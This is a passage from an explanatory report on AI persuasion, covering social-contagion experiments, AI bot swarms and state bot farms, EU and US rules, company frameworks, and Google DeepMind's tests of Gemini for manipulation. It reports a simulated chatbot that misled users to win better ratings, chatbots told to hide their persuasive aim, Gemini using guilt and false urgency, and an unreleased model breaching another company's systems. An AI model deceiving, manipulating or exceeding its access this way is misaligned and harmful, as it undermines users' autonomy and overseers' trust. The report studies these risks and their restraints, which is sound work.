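The researchers chose at random who saw the banner, so they could also compare the friends of people who saw it with the friends of people who didn't. Users had 149 friends on average, and the researchers counted the ten or so who interacted with a user most as close friends. Each close friend who saw the banner with faces raised a user's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points, while other friends made no detectable difference. Bond and colleagues estimate that the banner produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

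The second figure, 0.224 points per close friend, is uncertain. When the researchers shuffled the assignments at random, 95% of the effects fell between −0.181 and 0.174, and 0.224 is not far outside that range.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. The direct effect was 0.24 points, after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. Each close friend who saw the banner added 0.10 points, and people had about five close friends under a stricter definition:

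extra votes through friends for each direct vote = 5 × 0.10 / 0.24 ≈ 2

This implies about 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 indirect ones. But the confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.03 to 0.44 points, so the true ratio of indirect to direct votes could be closer to one or much higher than two.

An opinion that someone gets from a chatbot may not spread this well. Voting is easy to pass on, because people announce it and can go to the polls together. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the influence may have happened face to face.

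### Bots that gave awards on Reddit

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether praise from a machine changes what people do and whether the change spreads. The researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments from 12 Reddit communities on subjects such as saving money, travel and books, and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions. In eight of these, the writer received a $1 award and a short private message from either an account that looked human or one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the writer's logic, empathy or integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The ninth group received nothing. Software also ran the "human" accounts, so the experiment tested the effect of what people believed about the sender.

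The researchers checked whether recipients wrote more and whether their writing showed more of the quality the message had praised, such as moral language. Over the next 12 hours, no award detectably increased how much people wrote, and recipients didn't adopt the praised quality in their writing. People who won a bot's lottery wrote less than those who received nothing.

Recipients were less likely to reply privately to a labeled bot than to an apparent human, a clear sign that labeled bots had less influence in this respect. The label made little difference to how much people wrote, since awards from apparent humans didn't increase it either. Oda and colleagues report no significant difference between a bot's lottery award and the same award from an apparent human, so the label may not explain why the bot's award backfired.

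After an apparently human user praised someone's integrity, that person's later posts got more votes and longer replies, which hinted that the influence spread to other users. This result is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The lottery result needs the same caution, because the researchers had planned such a correction but reported uncorrected figures.

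The experiment had only about 270 people in each condition, far too few to detect an effect as small as the one on Facebook. An earlier Reddit experiment with larger groups found that anonymous awards did encourage people to write. Still, a brief message from a stranger had little effect on Reddit, like the banner without friends' faces on Facebook. Like the Zurich researchers, Oda and colleagues didn't ask users for consent, but they avoided sensitive topics and sent praise instead of arguments.

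### Changing whom people listen to

An AI account can also affect a group by changing which people its members follow. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), 1,265 people rated how much they believed political statements, read three other responses and then revised their ratings. For some participants, one of the three came from a bot that argued for the correct answer in a style tailored to the reader. Participants who saw the bot's response moved 0.35 points toward the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for people who saw only human responses. About 70% of these participants chose to follow the bot at least once.

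The researchers also report that the bot led people to follow more accurate humans, but their method alone could have produced this result. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4, the humans people followed averaged 1.55 in the group with the bot and 2.02 in the control group. Before averaging, the researchers removed the most accurate account each person followed, which was the bot if the person followed it and a human otherwise. Suppose everyone follows three accounts and chooses at random among humans who score 1, 2 and 3. Someone in the control group follows all three humans, and removing the best leaves an average of 2.5. Someone who follows the bot and two of the humans loses only the bot, leaving an average of 2 across the possible pairs. That gap of 0.5 is slightly larger than the one the researchers found. The experiment on X, in which the algorithm led people to follow more conservative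 accounts, is better evidence that machines can influence whom people follow.

Chatbots may also change how their users treat other people. In an 83-person experiment, people who had talked to a chatbot that always agreed with them were more agreeable in later conversations with others (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*).

Some effects appear only at the group level. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI system suggested messages to people discussing politics in small groups. The suggestions could reduce people's tendency to separate by opinion. But how much a person used the suggestions didn't predict changes in the diversity of opinions around that person, so a study of individual users could have missed the effect.

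### Whether one model makes people more alike

Human advisers are biased too, but their biases differ and partly cancel out. If 1,000 advisers each lean 5 points one way or the other at random, their average lean will typically be about 0.16 points (5 divided by the square root of 1,000). If everyone asks the same chatbot and it leans 5 points, the average lean is still 5 points. Real advisers are not fully independent, since many read the same newspapers, but they still differ more than copies of one model.

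There is good evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that across 880,000 texts, style became more uniform and less complex while the core content stayed the same. But similar wording doesn't imply similar opinions. Two letters to a newspaper can use the same polished phrases, one to argue for rent caps and the other to argue against them.

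Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, measured similarity in wording and in ideas separately across 61,565 pieces of code from 285 programming contests. Programmers often need an arbitrary number, called a seed, to make random steps repeatable, and many use 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT was released to 91.9% in May 2026. Details such as variable names also became more alike, but the similarity of people's approaches to the problem did not change significantly. Approaches were slightly more similar in contests with more AI-written code.

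Burtch's explanation is that people choose the approach themselves and leave the details to the AI. If so, it matters what people ask for. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter against rent caps has already chosen the opinion, while someone who asks what to think about them leaves that choice to the chatbot too. Unlike political discussion, programming contests also reward people for finding a better approach than their rivals.

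Heavy use of AI can also change the position a text takes. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Essays by people who had the AI write much of the text were more alike than those by people without AI, and the share that took no side was 69% higher. Light users' essays were about as varied as those of people without AI. But participants chose how much to use the AI, and those with no firm opinion may have relied on it most. Even if the AI did make the essays more neutral, the writers' own opinions may not have changed.

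Their second test avoids the problem that people choose for themselves whether to use AI. They gave three models 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021 and asked for revisions. When the students revised their own essays, they had made small changes in many directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction and toward supporting self-driving cars. Some edits changed the student's conclusion even when the researchers had asked only for grammar corrections.

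A shared bias matters most when an institution combines many people's judgments. Abdulhai and colleagues also examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that detection software classified as human-written and one that it classified as AI-written. The reviews classified as AI-written gave scores one point higher on average.

There is less evidence that AI makes people's decisions or opinions more alike. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The effect was not significantly weaker for subjective decisions than for those with a correct answer, so people weren't only learning the right answer. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that discussion reduced the distance between a group's most extreme opinions by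 0.56 points if members had first reflected with an AI's guidance, compared with 0.37 in ordinary groups. But different groups may have settled on different views, so greater agreement within groups doesn't show that opinions became more alike across the whole population.

### Faking a consensus

AI accounts could also make an opinion seem more widely shared than it is. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about "swarms" of AI accounts that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate toward a goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. These swarms would need little human supervision and could work across several platforms. They would also be harder to catch than older bot networks, whose accounts often behaved alike.

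People may judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. That is reasonable if the others made up their minds independently. But if one operator runs fifty accounts that oppose rent caps, a reader may count them as fifty independent opinions.

The music-market experiment supports the first part of this argument, since visible download counts changed which songs became popular. The idea that a swarm could do the same to political opinion is a prediction, and Schroeder and colleagues say the outcome depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts. They also cite a study of Russia's human-run campaign on Twitter in 2016, which found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content. AI could make such a campaign cheaper and faster, but that wouldn't help much if the posts still reached the same 1%.

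There are several reported cases of governments and private groups running fake accounts:

- In July 2024, the US Justice Department (2024) announced a search of 968 accounts that Russian actors had used in an AI-enhanced bot farm.
- OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes Russian and Iranian operations that used fake journalists and a think tank, and also posted comments in bulk.
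- TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reports that X identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts. About 200 of them posted against AI data centers, amplifying what real Americans were already saying.
- The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that ran thousands of autonomous AI bots on social media.

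The last case comes closest to a swarm. Together, the cases show that operators are trying to influence people with fake accounts, but counting accounts doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind or misjudged public opinion. The effect would be especially hard to assess in the data center case, because some of the apparent agreement was real.

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones. Platforms often reward outrage and fear, and an honest operator can't pretend that its accounts are people.

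### When the control group has treated friends

An experiment that assigns individuals to treatment or control can miss part of a chatbot's effect if some of its influence reaches the control group. In *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020) call this kind of spillover "interference".

Suppose a chatbot moves each user by 4 points. Everyone has four friends, and each friend who uses the chatbot moves them by another point. If everyone used it, opinion would move by 8 points. The table shows what an experiment would measure if it gave the chatbot to half the population:

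| How researchers assign the chatbot | Change in treatment group | Change in control group | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| To individuals at random | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 | 4 |
| To whole groups, with all friends in the same group | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 |
| To whole groups, with one friend in four outside | 4 + 3 + 0.5 = 7.5 | 0.5 | 7 |

Assigning individuals to treatment or control misses half the total effect because people in both groups have treated friends. In the Facebook experiment, an extreme case, about 98% of users saw the banner with faces, including nearly all the friends of people in the control group, so the researchers had to estimate the spread between friends separately. When a chatbot experiment recruits a few thousand people, few of them know each other, so the control group stays unaffected by the treatment, but the experiment can't detect any spread.

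If groups are separate enough, assigning whole groups to treatment or control can give an unbiased estimate of the total effect, according to *Inspection-Guided Randomization* (2024). On a social network, researchers first have to find such groups. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video platform Kuaishou does this. Its software uses follows, comments, likes, shares and messages to measure how closely users are connected. It then puts closely connected users in the same cluster, splits any cluster that gets too large, and randomly assigns whole clusters. In a test of a feature for sharing videos, this greatly reduced spillover between the treatment and control groups.

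The clusters may differ in other ways, however. *Minimizing Interference and Selection Bias in Network Experiment Design* (2020) gives the example of a treated cluster made up mostly of Democrats from Oklahoma and a control cluster made up mostly of Republicans from New York. Using many small clusters makes such imbalances less likely to matter, but it also puts more friends in different clusters.

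Group assignment also makes estimates less precise, because people in the same cluster tend to resemble each other. If opinions within clusters of 100 people have a correlation of 0.05, 10,000 participants provide only as much information as about 1,700 individually assigned ones:

10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 1,700

Kuaishou recovers some of the lost precision by adjusting for how users behaved before the experiment. Without this adjustment, researchers would need about six times as many participants to measure an effect with the same precision. That would make it much harder to detect effects as small as the covert chatbot's 0.034 SD, which was barely detectable among 3,160 individually assigned people.

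## Disclosure, law and company limits: what is done to restrain the influence

The simplest restraint on a persuasive AI system is a label telling people that it is an AI. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Such labels greatly improve transparency, but they don't seem to make the chatbot less persuasive.

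### Labels and warnings

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

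On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). It also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews earlier studies, which had mixed results. In one, people thought an adviser was less competent when they learned it was an AI system, but were just as willing to use its advice. In another, people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought AI had written them. However, Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match its effect on their opinions. A label can therefore lower trust in the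 source without making the message less persuasive.

Labeling a chatbot as AI may fail because people already know it is one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested this on 1,500 British adults in July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim.

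| What people saw | Average shift toward the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

Even without a label, at least 98% of people knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Learning its purpose made people argue back more and think worse of the campaign. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the purpose from the effect of learning that the chatbot had been told to hide it, which might itself annoy people. People could also get used to such notices and stop reading them.

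A general warning can help too, even if it doesn't reveal a particular chatbot's aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade, and that models may present information selectively. They estimate that the warnings cut opinion change by 48% across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection. Trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

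The 48% estimate may be too high. The warnings reduced the shift by about 2.1 points, while people who got no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, so the reduction was about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently, so the 48% overstates how certain the protection is.

Warnings don't work against every kind of influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to a flattering chatbot about a personal quarrel. A banner warning about flattery changed what they thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. Warnings also failed to protect people from the influence of the slanted writing assistants. People seem better at resisting arguments against their opinions than at resisting agreement, or suggestions that appear while they are writing a sentence.

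Another approach is to teach people to recognize persuasive techniques before they meet them. Psychologists call this inoculation because people practice on weakened examples. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos with examples of scapegoating, false choices and emotional language. This training might help against hostile posts in a feed. But chatbots have changed political opinions mainly by giving people a lot of information, and learning to spot scapegoating is no particular defense against 25 plausible claims, several of them false.

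All these measures work only if someone reveals the purpose or shows the warning, and a foreign influence operation won't do either. A company that secretly slanted its assistant wouldn't say so, although a general warning from someone else could still make users more careful. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. If they are right, disclosure can cover the most effective kind of chatbot persuasion, though not the covert kind.

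### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2, 2025. The ban applies only to systems that meet four conditions. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the ban, but they aren't legally binding.

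**Technique.** The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives images that flash by too fast to notice as an example of a subliminal technique. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that under the guidelines it is enough for the system to use such techniques, even if no person intends to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". This matters for systems that learn to manipulate during training, such as the simulated booking chatbot that misled its users to get better ratings.

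The technique must aim to distort someone's behavior substantially, or have that effect. The guidelines borrow this idea from EU consumer law. A change of opinion alone may not meet the condition, because the article is about behavior.

To count as manipulation, the system must make people appreciably less able to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. This condition separates manipulation from changing someone's mind with good evidence.

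The result must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Arthur Cox lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and says the assessment should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects accumulate.

Two systems from earlier experiments show how much the ban leaves out. The judgments in this table are a plausible reading, since no court has ruled on either system:

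| Condition | X's ranked feed | Book-selling chatbot told to hide its persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably not met, because ranking posts by predicted reactions isn't in itself deceptive | Probably met, because it hid its aim and played down other books |
| Distorted behavior | Possibly met, because people followed more conservative accounts | Probably met, because it led more shoppers to choose a sponsored book |
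| Impaired decision | Doubtful, because users could read and judge each post | Probably met, because shoppers didn't know why the descriptions were one-sided |
| Significant harm | Hard to show | Not met, because a shopper would lose only the price of an e-book |

The chatbot falls outside the ban only because books are cheap. If it secretly steered people who were already in debt toward an expensive loan, it could meet all four conditions. Ordinary EU consumer law fits the e-book case better because it covers misleading sales practices even when each customer loses little.

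The ban is harder to apply to the feed, because the feed's effect on any one person is small and a changed opinion about the war in Ukraine isn't clearly a harm. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that personalized advertising is also "not inherently manipulative" under the guidelines, provided it avoids the banned techniques. The ban therefore works much better for serious harm to identifiable people than for small political effects on millions.

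### Rules for feeds, political ads and bots

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with feeds more directly. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Users can therefore choose a feed that doesn't use their personal data to predict what will make them angry.

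But users have to choose that version, and most people keep the default. The alternative also doesn't have to be chronological. A platform could show everyone the most popular posts, which would still influence which posts succeed. Users who switch the algorithm off also still follow the accounts they followed because of it.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political ads to carry a label and name their sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data to choose who sees an ad, the ad must also come with an explanation of how. The regulation helps people recognize paid persuasion, but it doesn't cover unpaid posts, which make up most of a feed. It also doesn't govern AI chatbots, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. The paper suggests that the regulation would be a better model for rules on persuasive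 AI than the AI label, because it makes advertisers reveal who is behind an ad and how they chose its audience.

The United States relies on narrower laws. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator can comply by disclosing the bot, so this law has the same weakness as an AI label. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits AI systems intended to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Federal law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve AI. This power could cover a sales chatbot that misleads customers, but not a chatbot that argues for a candidate.

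California also regulates the most advanced models, but its Transparency in Frontier AI Act is about catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The act would probably not cover a chatbot that shifted every voter's views by one point.

### What AI companies promise

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have rules against manipulation, but only Google's current safety framework defines a level of manipulative ability that would trigger extra precautions before release. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google could then release the model publicly only if a review found the remaining risk acceptable.

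Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for a "substantial" change. In its review, Google can also consider whether competitors' models already have the same ability and weaker safeguards. This is a reasonable way to judge how much harm one more model would add, but if every company did this, each could use the others' models to justify releasing its own.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, also set a threshold for persuasion, which it tracked alongside dangers such as biological weapons. The highest level was a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, which criticizes the company's decision to remove persuasion from the framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead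 rely on its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

One critic told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's decision was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher outside OpenAI defended it, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and that its harms are less clear-cut than those of a chemical weapon. The argument about harms is convincing, since the same ability can talk someone into or out of a conspiracy theory. The argument about testing is less convincing now that several teams have run large experiments with unreleased instructions and ordinary participants, although these experiments can't show how many people a released model would reach.

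Manipulation is back among the risks OpenAI formally assesses, partly because of EU rules. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers influence operations and election interference under "harmful manipulation". But it sets no levels for this risk, although it does for cyberattacks, and OpenAI says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model breached another company's systems.

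For everyday behavior, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models for large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Anthropic's main rules are in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which says Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Anthropic also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of Google's framework, mentioned highly persuasive models as a potential risk but set no threshold, because the company thought the ability wasn't well enough understood.

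Writing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against companies' own rules, gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79%, but a lower score for avoiding political manipulation. Newer models may do better.

These policies can address influence that laws and labels miss, including slanted answers that nobody would recognize as persuasion. But they depend on the company following them, so they offer little protection if the company itself wants to steer its users. They also don't bind someone who downloads another developer's model and removes its safeguards, and they don't cover the ranking of posts on a social network.

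### Testing a model for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind have published the most detailed method for testing a model against a threshold like Google's. In the finance part of their Gemini 3 Pro studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either read cards that favored one fund or talked to the model, which secretly favored one. Afterwards they divided the money again and decided whether to invest a small real bonus in their chosen strategy.

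The researchers counted two kinds of change in belief: people switching to the model's side, and people who were undecided or already on that side moving further toward it. They also used another language model to check Gemini's replies on public policy for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told Gemini to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal.

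In public policy, the version of Gemini that manipulated more was not significantly more persuasive than the other, though both changed more minds than the cards did. People were less likely to change their minds when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and Gemini may have used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting.

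Results in one area also didn't predict results in another. Gemini had the most influence in finance and the least in health, where the version without instructions to manipulate was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs. That may be partly because the health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were unusually persuasive. Participants in India often responded differently from those in the United Kingdom and the United States. A company that tested only its model's effect on British opinions about public policy could therefore miss a serious problem with financial advice in India.

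The studies measure only whether a conversation changes one person's choice more than a set of cards does, while the threshold concerns severe harm across society. To connect the two, Google would have to estimate how many people would have such conversations, how long the effects would last and how much harm the changed choices would do. The studies also tested the model only in conversation, not in writing posts for thousands of fake accounts, and they didn't examine relationships that last for months.

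### Whether restraints would catch honest persuasion

A broad ban on AI systems that change people's minds would do a lot of damage, because it could cover chatbots that persuade smokers to quit or talk people out of conspiracy theories, and financial assistants that warn against bad loans. Orchinik and Rand's warning could also make people resist good evidence along with bad, because it encourages suspicion of chatbots in general. Public health agencies might hesitate to use chatbots openly, since people who learned about a campaign's hidden aim supported stronger penalties for it.

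The EU ban largely avoids this problem because it applies only to systems that meet all four conditions. The guidelines also protect "lawful persuasion", which DLA Piper describes as appealing to reason and emotions while being open about the system's aims and how it works. The ban does not cover a chatbot that says it wants to help someone quit smoking and gives accurate reasons. However, such a narrow ban also leaves out most of the influence that experiments have measured.

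For the remaining cases, requiring a chatbot to disclose its purpose is better than a ban, because it forbids nothing and honest persuaders have less to lose from it. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't clearly weaken its effect. Disclosure halved the policy chatbot's effect, but people also learned that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, an instruction an honest campaign wouldn't have given.

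Requiring accuracy separates good influence from bad even more directly, since it made a chatbot much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly worse at arguing against them. The rule would be hard to enforce on disputed political questions, because regulators would have to decide which claims are true. A model could also still mislead people by leaving out facts. But a company can apply the rule to its own chatbot without banning persuasion, and outsiders can check the chatbot's claims.
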